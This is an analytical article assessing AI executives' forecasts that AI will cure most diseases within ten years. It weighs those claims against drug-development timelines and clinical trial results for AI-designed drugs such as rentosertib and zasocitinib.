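# AI company leaders' predictions that AI will cure most diseases within a decade

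## What is being predicted, and what curing a disease involves

Since 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies have said, in stronger and weaker forms, that AI could cure most diseases within about ten years. The best known are Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their colleagues have made similar forecasts. In November 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted huge medical advances within 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026).

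### What, by when, and on what condition

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) expected 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. By this he means, roughly, AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs in millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

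That condition makes the prediction's deadline depend on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2026, the deadline falls between 2031 and 2036. If it arrives in 2035, the deadline falls between 2040 and 2045, and if it never arrives, there is no deadline. Someone who heard only "within ten years" in October 2024 would expect the result by October 2034, whatever happened to AI in the meantime.

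Other conditions are much vaguer. In November 2026, Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock market listing. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in the video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". That sentence had no condition, but he added that "if we do this right" an age of miracles could follow. That condition is hard to test, because anyone can say afterwards that people did not do it right.

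Headline writers tend to keep the outcome and the date but drop the condition, probably because it takes up space and weakens the news. The headline of Mion's Fox Business article, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026), gives an outcome and a date, but powerful AI appears neither there nor in the summary beneath it. When an interviewer asked Hassabis in April 2025 whether AI could end all disease, he answered, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." Business Today (2025) headlined its report of the interview "AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years", leaving out "maybe" and "or so".

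Altman's case is odder because he had given no date. He wrote in September 2025 that if AI stayed on its expected path, then "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute" it could work out how to cure cancer. (Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.) The Independent covered this under the headline *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer*, which turned a condition about computing power into a forecast about time. Some articles did keep the conditions attached to a prediction. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) noted just below its headline that Amodei's 2024 timeline depended on powerful AI.

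### Cure, treatment, prevention, elimination and eradication

A cure is an intervention after which the disease is gone and treatment can stop. Hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver, is a recent example. A course of tablets lasting two or three months clears the virus in more than nine out of ten patients, who then need no more medicine for it. Treatment reduces or controls a disease without necessarily ending it. Daily tablets for HIV, for example, suppress the virus so well that many patients can expect a nearly normal lifespan, but some of the virus lies dormant in their cells, and in almost everyone who stops the tablets it comes back, usually within weeks. Most medicines for long-term illness, such as insulin for diabetes, also control the disease without curing it.

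Prevention stops a disease from starting. The vaccine against human papillomavirus, for example, prevents most cervical cancers but does not treat existing tumours.

Elimination and eradication describe whole populations. Elimination means that a disease no longer occurs in a region, though it can return. Canada eliminated measles in 1998 and lost its elimination status in November 2025, after a single strain had circulated there for more than a year. Eradication means that a disease no longer occurs anywhere. Smallpox is the only human disease that has been eradicated. The last natural case was in 1977, the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and countries stopped vaccinating the public against it.

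Even specialists have used these words loosely. In a paper published by the CDC, the US public health agency, Dowdle listed four competing definitions of eradication, ranging from the extinction of the germ to a halt in its spread within one area. The Communication Initiative's *Control, Elimination, Eradication and Re-emergence of Infectious Diseases* summarises an argument that officials who misunderstood the terms cut back their programmes after reaching a target, and so let diseases return. Its example is polio, which spread out of Nigeria from 2003.

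Both terms also come from the study of infections, where public health workers can stop a disease from passing from one patient to the next. Heart disease, Alzheimer's and most cancers do not spread between people. They develop anew in each generation as people age, so nobody can eradicate them the way vaccinators eradicated smallpox. The nearest equivalent would be to prevent or cure almost every case, indefinitely and in every country. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* uses the phrase "the end of disease" for what Hassabis thinks is within reach, which does not correspond to any of the five terms.

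Amodei's 2024 essay was more careful on this point than the 2026 video. For Alzheimer's he predicted prevention and warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse, so the prediction could come true in full while people who already had the disease gained little. For heart disease and diabetes he predicted improved treatment. For cancer he wrote of "elimination", but he used the word more loosely than public health does, to mean cutting new cases and deaths by 95% or more, with some rare and difficult cancers perhaps remaining. He also distinguished inventing a cure from ridding the world of the disease, which depends on poverty, institutions and whether people accept the treatment.

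### Three ways to count "most diseases"

Curing "most" diseases could mean curing more than half of all named diseases, or curing the diseases that cause more than half of all deaths or more than half of all lost years of healthy life. Epidemiologists measure lost years of healthy life in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The total for a disease is the number of years people lose by dying early plus the equivalent of the healthy years they lose while living with it.

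Suppose that AI ended all cardiovascular disease (disease of the heart and blood vessels) and nothing else. Cardiovascular disease caused one in three deaths worldwide in 2023, according to Scimex's *Heart-related diseases caused 1-in-3 deaths globally in 2023*, which also gives the number of deaths. *Global, Regional, and National Burden of Cardiovascular Diseases and Risk Factors* (Gregory Roth and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much harm it does. The usual source for worldwide totals is the Global Burden of Disease study, whose latest edition appears in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025).

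| Way of counting | Cardiovascular disease in 2023 | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Named diseases | 18 of 375 | about 5% |
| Deaths | 19.2 million | about 33% |
| Healthy years lost | 437 million of 2.80 billion DALYs | about 16% |

The same achievement amounts to a twentieth of all disease by number of diseases, a third by deaths, or a sixth by DALYs. The first figure is the roughest, because the 375 conditions include injuries and the two papers may not divide diseases into equally narrow categories. The figure for deaths overstates the achievement, since people who avoid a heart attack die later of something else. DALYs account for this better, because a death at 85 adds far fewer of them than a death at 40.

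Conversely, if AI cured every disease except cardiovascular ones, it would have cured about 95% of named diseases, but the causes of a third of today's deaths would remain.

Counting diseases by name also makes the answer depend on who drew up the list. *The burden and trend of diseases and their risk factors in Australia* reports that the 2019 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study had 22, 174 or 301 causes, depending on how finely they were divided. Catalogues of rare diseases, most of them genetic, have more than 6,000 entries. A company that cured 4,000 of those and no common illness could truthfully say it had cured most diseases, but death rates would hardly change.

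Amodei seems to have chosen the conditions on his list for investors by how much harm they do, since he named only four and they include the biggest killers. But each of the four is a broad category. Cancer alone is hundreds of diseases, as The Independent pointed out in its report on Altman, and a drug that cures one may do nothing for another.

### How a medicine reaches patients

Researchers developing a new medicine usually start with a target, which is a molecule in the body or in a germ, most often a protein, that plays a part in the disease. They then look for a second molecule that will attach to the target and change what it does. They revise this molecule many times until it is potent, reaches the right tissue and stays in the body long enough to work. Next they test it in cells and animals, largely to find out whether it is poisonous and at what dose.

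Trials in people come in three phases, and most drugs that enter phase 1 are never approved. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, typically in a few dozen volunteers. In phase 2, doctors give the drug to patients, often one or two hundred, and look for early signs of benefit. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If phase 3 goes well, the company sends its results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, whose staff check the data and the manufacturing before they allow sales.

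| Step | Rough duration | Thinking or waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | months to decades | mostly thinking, with experiments to check it |
| Designing a molecule | one to four years | mostly thinking, with rounds of making and testing |
| Laboratory and animal tests | one to two years | mostly waiting |
| Phase 1 | several months to a year | mostly waiting |
| Phase 2 | one to two years | mostly waiting |
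| Phase 3 | one to four years, sometimes more | mostly waiting |
| Regulatory review | six months to a year | reading, questions and waiting |

"Thinking" here means work that a faster or cleverer mind could finish sooner. "Waiting" is the time that cells, animals or people take to respond. Amodei, who trained in biology, accepts that much of the waiting is real. He says growing cells or running a chemical reaction can take days or weeks "with no obvious way to speed it up". Animal experiments can take months, and human experiments often take years, or decades if they measure long-term outcomes.

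The division is approximate. Finding a target also involves a lot of laboratory work, and a trial also involves a lot of office work, such as designing it, recruiting patients and writing it up. According to Constantin, Anthropic's founders told investors that their company's work can cut the time it takes to write trial reports "from months to minutes". That saves significant time, but patients still have to take the drug for as long as the trial requires.

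How long trial participants must take a drug depends on which of the five outcomes it is meant to bring about. For hepatitis C, doctors count a patient as cured if a blood test finds no virus twelve weeks after the last tablet. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to enrol people who do not yet have the disease and wait, probably for years, until enough of those on the placebo develop it. The preventive goals in Amodei's essay may therefore take the longest to prove, however quickly someone finds the drugs.

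Some of the company heads' statements fit only the early steps. Hassabis told CBS that it takes on average "10 years and billions of dollars to design just one drug", and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. Ten years is a common estimate for the whole process, including trials, but months or weeks is plausible only for the design. Altman's phrase "figure out how to cure cancer" likewise describes working out a cure. He was more explicit in October 2026, when he said he hoped AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026) reports that he called this an early step, with testing and FDA review still to come.

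The thinking is still a substantial part of the total. Scientists identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989, and US regulators approved sofosbuvir, a drug that blocks the enzyme the virus uses to copy itself, at the end of 2013. Human testing took about five of those 24 years. For roughly the first ten years, researchers had no good way to make the virus multiply in laboratory cells, so they had no practical way to see whether a drug was stopping it.

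## Demis Hassabis: from protein structures to the end of disease

Demis Hassabis trained in computer science and neuroscience, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google four years later. In 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis left the post in August 2026. He still heads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google's parent, Alphabet, set up in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, so he has a commercial interest in his predictions about medicine.

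### The exchange on 60 Minutes

CBS broadcast the interview on 20 April 2025. Hassabis told the correspondent, Scott Pelley, that AI might cut drug design to months or weeks. He said this sounded incredible, but that people had once thought the same about protein structures. He added that "one day maybe" AI would help to cure all disease. Pelley asked, "The end of disease?" Hassabis replied, "I think that's within reach," and then made the remark that was quoted in headlines, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025) prints the exchange from "one day maybe" onward.

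Hassabis volunteered the hope without a date. He gave the date a moment later, in reply to a phrase of Pelley's, and hedged it twice. "I don't see why not" is also weak support for a forecast, because he is saying only that he knows of no obstacle, without giving a reason to expect success by then. His reasons have to come from the rest of the interview and from what he has said elsewhere.

Some outlets altered his words. Bizz Buzz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis envisions AI eradicating disease within a decade* (2025) quotes him as saying that it takes a decade to "develop a single drug", whereas CBS News has "design just one drug". The change of verb makes his ten-year figure accurate, but it also makes his next sentence a promise that AI will shorten clinical trials to a few months. AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future* quotes a milder forecast, about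 curing "many diseases", that does not appear in CBS's own article.

### From a string of amino acids to a drug

A protein is a string of smaller molecules called amino acids, and a gene specifies their order. In the body, the string folds into a three-dimensional shape within milliseconds. Hassabis argues that if AI can predict the shape from the order of amino acids, biologists can use the shape to help work out what the protein does. This helps them see what has gone wrong in a disease. Drug designers can then look for a molecule that fits the protein and corrects the fault.

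AlphaFold dealt with the first part of this, which biologists had been unable to solve for fifty years. Hassabis estimates in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google colleague, that an average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, too many for any computer to try. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 150,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over several decades. The system learned which folds are plausible, so it searches only a tiny fraction of the possibilities and finishes in seconds. Over about a year, DeepMind ran it on all 200 million proteins known to science and put the results in a free public database.

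Almost all of the 200 million proteins belong to bacteria, plants and other species, so the total is less relevant to human medicine than it sounds. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and DeepMind had already published predictions for nearly all of their proteins in July 2021. AlphaFold also gives each part of a structure a confidence score, and only 58% of the positions in the human set had confident predictions. Many of the others are in stretches of protein that have no fixed shape to predict.

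Hassabis calls the output of AlphaFold 2, the version behind the Nobel Prize, a "static snapshot". AlphaFold 3, which followed in 2024, also models how a protein fits together with another molecule, such as a possible drug, but designing a drug requires knowing much more than that.

| What the designer needs to know | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| The protein's shape | AlphaFold 2, with experiments as a check |
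| Where a candidate molecule attaches | AlphaFold 3, with experiments as a check |
| How tightly it attaches | Newer software, then laboratory tests |
| How the protein moves and changes shape | Mostly experiments and physical simulation |
| What this does to the rest of the cell | Experiments in cells and animals |
| Whether it helps patients, and is safe | Trials in people |

Isomorphic has been working through this list. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that the company's software, IsoDDE, estimates how tightly a compound will bind, which helps chemists decide which candidates are worth making. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that the structure of a protein is "only one small part" of drug discovery, according to the transcript in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*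 (2026). He said he set up Isomorphic to produce further breakthroughs on the scale of AlphaFold, mainly in chemistry. AlphaFold's limits therefore don't refute his view, because he is betting that his teams can repeat its success on the other problems.

Hassabis's own criteria for choosing problems suggest that AI is better suited to designing drug molecules than to finding out whether they cure disease. He told Manyika that he looks for problems with a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective that a computer can measure. Protein folding met all three criteria. Designing a molecule that binds to a given protein comes close, because chemists can make and test thousands of compounds and measure how well each one binds. Finding out whether changing that protein cures a disease fits much less well, because each new data point is a human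 trial that may last years, nobody has a reliable simulator of a patient, and few common diseases have a quick measurement that can stand in for a cure.

Sickle-cell disease shows how long it can take to get from a protein's structure to a treatment. In the 1950s the biochemist Vernon Ingram traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Max Perutz published a three-dimensional structure of haemoglobin in 1960. Scientists then knew the protein's structure, its function and the fault that caused the disease, in one of the simplest cases in medicine. In 2019 US regulators approved the first drug that attaches to haemoglobin to stop the cells from sickling, but Pfizer withdrew it in 2024 after trial data raised concerns about deaths and painful crises among patients. Apart from a bone-marrow transplant, the nearest thing to a cure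 is a pair of gene therapies approved in 2023, in which doctors alter the patient's own blood stem cells so that they make a working form of haemoglobin. These therapies did not require a small molecule designed to fit the faulty protein. With better design software, chemists might well have found the 2019 drug decades earlier, but they would still have needed trials in patients to show that it was not safe enough.

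For most diseases, the underlying fault is uncertain. At Davos, Hassabis gave Alzheimer's as an example of a disease in which proteins misfold. Drug makers already have antibodies that clear one of those proteins, amyloid, from the brain. In its main trial, one of these antibodies, lecanemab, slowed patients' decline by about 27% over 18 months but did not stop it. Amyloid may be only part of the cause, or doctors may be removing it too late, and a more exact picture of its shape would not settle which. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe argued in 2022 that lack of a protein structure seldom holds up a drug project, and that drugs usually fail in trials because their makers chose the wrong target or because of unforeseen side effects.

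### Why faster design does not shorten the rest

Hassabis applied the ten-year figure to design alone on 60 Minutes, but at Davos he applied it to the whole path from target to market. If design takes three of those ten years and AI cuts it to one month, design becomes 36 times faster, but the drug still takes about seven years to reach the market, so the whole path is less than a third shorter. Cutting design from a month to an hour would save only one more month. Even if design took no time, the laboratory and animal tests, the three trial phases and the regulator's review would take roughly four to ten years in total, based on the rough ranges given earlier for each step.

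Hassabis seems to see the balance differently. In an interview in Nickson (2026), *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, he said that searching for the right molecule is what "takes all the time, and a lot of the cost", although researchers must still validate it in trials "at the final step". This seems wrong for a typical drug, because the trials alone usually take longer than the design. Nickson objected in his commentary that if validation still takes ten years, a cure is still ten years away. Ten years is too long for validation alone, because that figure includes design, but the objection still holds with a smaller number. Nickson did not raise it with Hassabis in the published part of the conversation.

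Isomorphic's progress gives a hint of which of them is closer. In the autumn of 2026 its president, Max Jaderberg, wrote that IsoDDE could search a space of about 10⁶⁰ possible drug molecules in days, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026). If so, the design part of Hassabis's forecast came true eighteen months after he made it, at least for some targets. By mid-November the company had not announced a first human trial. This fits the view that most of the waiting comes after design, though it is not a failure, since the software is new.

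Faster drug design could also help by letting a company design many drugs at once. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026) quotes Hassabis as wanting a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year". He puts the industry's success rate at about 10%. If 300 candidates a year entered trials and one in ten succeeded, Isomorphic would bring out 30 new medicines a year. US regulators now approve around 50 a year from all companies combined. That would be a remarkable output for one firm, but over ten years it would amount to 300 medicines, many of them probably treatments rather than cures, and there are thousands of named diseases.

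AI might also raise the success rate, which is perhaps the best reply open to Hassabis. A molecule that binds only to its target should cause fewer side effects, and one that reaches the right tissue should have a better chance of working. But a better molecule would not help if the drug were aimed at the wrong target, and researchers need to understand the disease to choose the right target.

His hopes for cheaper drug development face the same difficulty. He told an audience at Stanford in 2026 that AI could cut the cost of a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions, or even "single millions" (McDowell, 2026). Profits from drugs for rich countries could then, he said, pay for cures that earn nothing. In the same talk, he gave the precedent of DeepMind sharing protein structures with an organisation that develops drugs for neglected diseases, so that its researchers could skip years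 of laboratory work. The low figures are believable for discovering a molecule, but a single large late-stage trial usually costs more than a few million dollars, so they could cover all of a drug's development only if trials also became far cheaper.

### Simulating a cell

Hassabis's answer to the complaint that biology is more than protein shapes is a virtual cell, a simulation accurate enough for scientists to experiment on instead of living cells. He has wanted to build one for over twenty years. He expects such experiments to be perhaps orders of magnitude faster than laboratory work, which researchers would then reserve for checking the results.

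He set out the route in his conversation with Manyika. AlphaFold 3 covers interactions between pairs of molecules, but in a living cell one interaction sets off another, and many involve more than two molecules. The next stage might be to model one such chain of interactions, called a pathway, then a simple cell such as yeast, then an organelle (a working part of a cell) from a more complex organism, and eventually an entire organism. He called the task "hugely complex" and gave no date for any stage.

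AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and a virtual cell would simulate what those proteins do in a cell. If researchers could switch a protein off in the simulation and see what happened, they could reject many wrong drug targets before spending years on them. Computation would also replace some of the lab work that now consists of waiting for cells to grow.

A model of a yeast cell would still be a long way from ending disease. Yeast is a single-celled fungus and does not get heart disease or dementia. Those illnesses develop over decades and involve several organs, the immune system and the way a person lives. Even a good model of a human heart cell would leave out most of that. Hassabis himself said at Davos that almost all of the search and design could happen on a computer, but that "eventually you have to test it in trials".

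This programme is difficult to fit into the decade he mentioned to Pelley. If curing the harder diseases depends on simulating human biology, researchers have to finish most of the stages above, use the results to find targets, design the drugs and test them in people, all by the mid-2030s. He could avoid the problem by arguing that drug makers can cure most diseases without a virtual cell, as they cured hepatitis C. But AlphaFold's success would then be weaker evidence of how long those cures will take.

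### How his wording changed from 2023 to 2026

Pelley had first interviewed Hassabis for 60 Minutes in April 2023. Hassabis talked about particular uses of the protein database, such as work on malaria vaccines and new antibiotics, and not about all disease. By March 2025, when Isomorphic raised $600 million, he was describing its mission as "one day solving all disease" with the help of AI. He started with that phrasing on 60 Minutes three weeks later, then gave a date in response to Pelley's question.

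At Davos in January 2026, the interviewer remarked that Hassabis says "solve" all disease rather than "cure". Hassabis did not respond to the point, and he has used both words. "Solve" is looser, since it could cover preventing a disease or keeping it under control. In the interview he spoke of "real step change progress in human health" and hoped that Isomorphic would be moving towards clinical trials by the end of the year. The only long-range date he gave was for science in general. Fortune (2026), in a separate article on the interview, quotes him as expecting a new golden era of discovery "in 10, 15 years' time".

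The Stanford conversation took place the week of Google's developer conference and came out in June. Hassabis again spoke of "solving all disease", but gave no date. He also complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in what they said about AI, and said the industry had to "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer". He did not mention his own forecast from the year before, though at least the second complaint seems to apply to it.

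Nickson, who interviewed Hassabis that same week, did mention that Hassabis thought curing all disease within ten years was possible. He then asked whether the commercial success of chatbots was getting in the way. Hassabis didn't repeat or correct the ten-year claim in his answer. He said that chatbots help pay for the science and that he would like to see more work in medicine.

In October he told the Wall Street Journal that health is where people may first feel the benefits of AI in their own lives, and that he saw difficult problems ahead but no insurmountable ones. The source is a Chinese account of the interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). This is close to his "I don't see why not", but without the ten-year timeframe. When Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November, his statement in the announcement from Isomorphic Labs (2026) was narrower still, listing models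 of biology, a deeper understanding of disease and getting the first drugs "towards clinical trials". The announcement does not mention all disease. Press releases are short and the omission may mean little, but the company had included that ambition in its funding statement twenty months earlier.

Hassabis stopped giving a date, but he still spoke of "all disease" until at least the middle of 2026. It is harder to tell how confident he remained, because over the same period he became much more confident about AI itself. In April 2025 he thought artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, was five to ten years away. At Stanford he said around 2030, give or take a year, and by October he was saying two to three years. If he believed that curing disease mainly required enough intelligence, he might have been expected to predict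 an earlier end to disease as well, but he did not do so in any of these statements. One plausible reason is that, with his first drugs about to enter trials, he has become more aware of how long the rest of drug development takes.

Hassabis also said at Stanford that specialised systems like AlphaFold could be curing diseases without waiting for general intelligence, so his forecast doesn't depend on it in the way that Amodei's depends on powerful AI. The decade he predicted therefore began on the day of the broadcast and ends in April 2035, or perhaps a year or two later, given that he said "or so". A new drug needs six or seven years of trials and review, so to reach patients by April 2035 it would have to enter its first human trial by about the end of 2028.

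## How AI-designed drugs have done in human trials

Isomorphic Labs, the company Hassabis is counting on to produce the medicines, has pushed back its first human trial by a year. In January 2025, Hassabis told a panel at Davos that Isomorphic would "hopefully have some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials" by the end of that year, and called this "the plan" (The Next Web, *Europe accelerates AI drug discovery as DeepMind spinoff targets trials this year*, 2025). That July, Colin Murdoch, then its president, said the company was preparing for human trials (Nolan, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*, 2025). By September, Hassabis was declining to give a date, though he told Bloomberg that the company had its "first few proof points" (Asianet Newsable).

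Hassabis gave a new date at Davos in January 2026, saying he expected the first trials by the end of the year. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) described this as a delay. He told Fortune at the same forum that the new date depended on the success of early tests of some cancer drugs. In April, Isomorphic's current president, Max Jaderberg, told a London audience that human studies were coming soon but gave no firm timeline, according to Mugglehead.

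In May Hassabis explained the missed date differently, telling Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant preclinical trials (tests in cells and animals), which Isomorphic had begun. Quartz (2026) reported that the company still aimed to reach human trials before the end of 2026. Hassabis may have misspoken, since "clinical" and "preclinical" sound alike, but Murdoch was talking about human trials six months after the Davos panel, so the company seems to have been planning for them.

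In its funding announcement of 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immune disease, "setting the stage for clinical entry", but gave no date. It had not announced a first human trial, with about six weeks of the year left. A delay of a year or two is ordinary in drug development. Isomorphic still has about two years before the end-of-2028 cutoff for getting a drug to patients within Hassabis's decade, though one drug would fall far short of ending disease.

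Despite this, investors have kept funding AI drug design. Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026, a total of $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. The two 2026 rounds were the largest in biotechnology that year, according to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026).

Drug companies have committed much less. Isomorphic Labs (2024) valued its new partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis at up to nearly $3 billion. Lilly paid $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, and they pay the rest only if the work reaches agreed milestones. Novartis doubled its programmes with Isomorphic to six in February 2025, and Johnson & Johnson signed a deal in January 2026. The blogger Dubach reads the Novartis expansion as a sign that its scientists liked what they saw. That seems right. The expansion may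 be better evidence than the funding rounds because Novartis's chemists have seen results that Isomorphic has not published, but it is still evidence about molecules in a laboratory.

### Rentosertib

Other companies have AI-designed drugs much further along. Insilico Medicine has taken rentosertib into phase 3 trials for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually scar and stiffen for no known reason. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and the approved drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

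Rentosertib is probably the best test so far of AI in drug discovery, because Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. Its software combined data on gene and protein activity in scarred tissue with analysis of biological networks, scientific papers and patents, then produced ranked lists of possible targets. An enzyme called TNIK, which few researchers had considered as a target for fibrosis, came top of one list. A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme, and chemists made and tested a selection of them. Going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024), which also describes a phase 1 safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

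The phase 2a trial, a small, early phase 2 trial, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients could keep taking their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after the deepest possible breath. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those taking the placebo.

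A gain is unusual because lung capacity normally only falls in this disease. Nintedanib, an approved drug, cuts the yearly loss from roughly 240 millilitres to about 115. But only 18 patients took the highest dose of rentosertib and 17 took the placebo. According to the trial paper, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 11 to 186 millilitres. The placebo group's interval ran from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76. These intervals overlap, so chance may account for a good part of the difference. Twelve weeks is also short for an illness that develops over years.

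Side effects were about as frequent on the drug as on the placebo. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026) mentions rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. Researchers will need to watch for liver problems in a longer trial, since patients would take this drug for life.

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in the phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The trial will compare the once-daily drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Its main measure is the annual rate of decline in lung capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy. Results seem unlikely before 2028, because the last patient to enrol must also complete a year of treatment.

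A recent trial of another drug for the same disease suggests how uncertain the outcome is. Bristol Myers Squibb tested admilparant, which is not known to be AI-designed, in about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the 60 mg dose beat the placebo but the 120 mg dose missed statistical significance. In rentosertib's phase 2a trial, by contrast, patients seemed to do better on higher doses, which was one of the more encouraging results. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial is also only a quarter the size of the admilparant trial, so the drug needs a bigger effect for the trial to give a clear answer. Chinese hospitals are leading it, and the FDA has been reluctant to approve drugs on Chinese data alone, so Insilico will probably need another large trial before it can sell rentosertib in the United States.

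### Zasocitinib and IAM1363

Zasocitinib, a tablet for psoriasis from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval than rentosertib. Nimbus Therapeutics, an American company, discovered the drug and sold it to Takeda for $4 billion upfront. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on the immune signals that cause the scaly patches of psoriasis.

Takeda's phase 3 programme covered nearly 3,000 people. One of its trials compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib (Sotyktu), a Bristol Myers Squibb drug that blocks the same enzyme, TYK2, and has been on the US market since 2022. Takeda announced in June 2026 that zasocitinib had performed better (Chu, *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that after 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely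 clear skin, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to zasocitinib's greater selectivity for TYK2 and to how long it blocks the enzyme's signal.

This is good evidence for part of Hassabis's case. Both drugs have the same target, so the difference in results comes from the molecule, and the better molecule completely cleared the skin of more than twice as many patients. But Bristol Myers Squibb had already shown that blocking TYK2 works in psoriasis, so Nimbus did not need AI to discover that. Zasocitinib is also not a cure. Nearly two-thirds of patients still had some psoriasis at 16 weeks, and the disease generally returns when people stop this kind of treatment.

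The FDA has accepted Takeda's application under priority review, which is faster than standard review, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The agency should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Iambic Therapeutics, a Californian company, is at a much earlier stage with IAM1363, a tablet for breast and other cancers whose growth is driven by the protein HER2. Iambic designed the drug to enter the brain, where these cancers often spread, and to avoid a closely related protein, because blocking that protein causes rashes and diarrhoea. The company says it began a human trial less than two years after starting the project. That phase 1 trial began in 2024, and it is too early to judge the drug. The target is again an old one, as doctors have treated HER2-positive breast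 cancer with the antibody trastuzumab since 1998.

Iambic raised $150 million when it listed on the stock market in October 2026, and its shares rose by more than half within days. Shares in earlier AI drug companies have done badly. *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public* (Bell, 2026) reports that Exscientia's shares had fallen by about 80% by the time it agreed in 2024 to sell itself to a rival, Recursion. Recursion's own shares have gone from $18 to just under $4. Share prices are a poor measure of whether drugs work, and many ordinary biotechnology companies also lost most of their value in those years. But several AI-designed drugs have disappointed. Exscientia's Japanese partner dropped DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that was widely described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, after phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema cream, BEN-2293, was safe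 in phase 2a but did no better than a placebo at relieving itching and inflammation.

### What counts as AI-designed

As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Zasocitinib could become the first in March, but only if people agree that it counts as AI-discovered. According to the tracker, companies can use AI to find a target, design a molecule or predict how it will behave, and there is no agreed threshold for the label.

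| Drug | How the company chose the target | How it designed the molecule | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | AI ranking of candidates | Generative AI, with chemists testing the output | Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib | Existing knowledge of TYK2 | Physics-based simulation and some machine learning | FDA review |
| IAM1363 | Existing knowledge of HER2 | Machine learning, with rapid laboratory testing | Early trials |

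Nimbus relied mainly on physics-based simulation, which calculates the forces between the atoms of a drug and its target to estimate how tightly the two will bind. These simulations use equations from physics and chemistry, whereas a machine-learning model learns patterns from data. Chemists had used them for decades before anyone called them AI. Nimbus also used machine learning, but outsiders can't easily tell how much difference it made.

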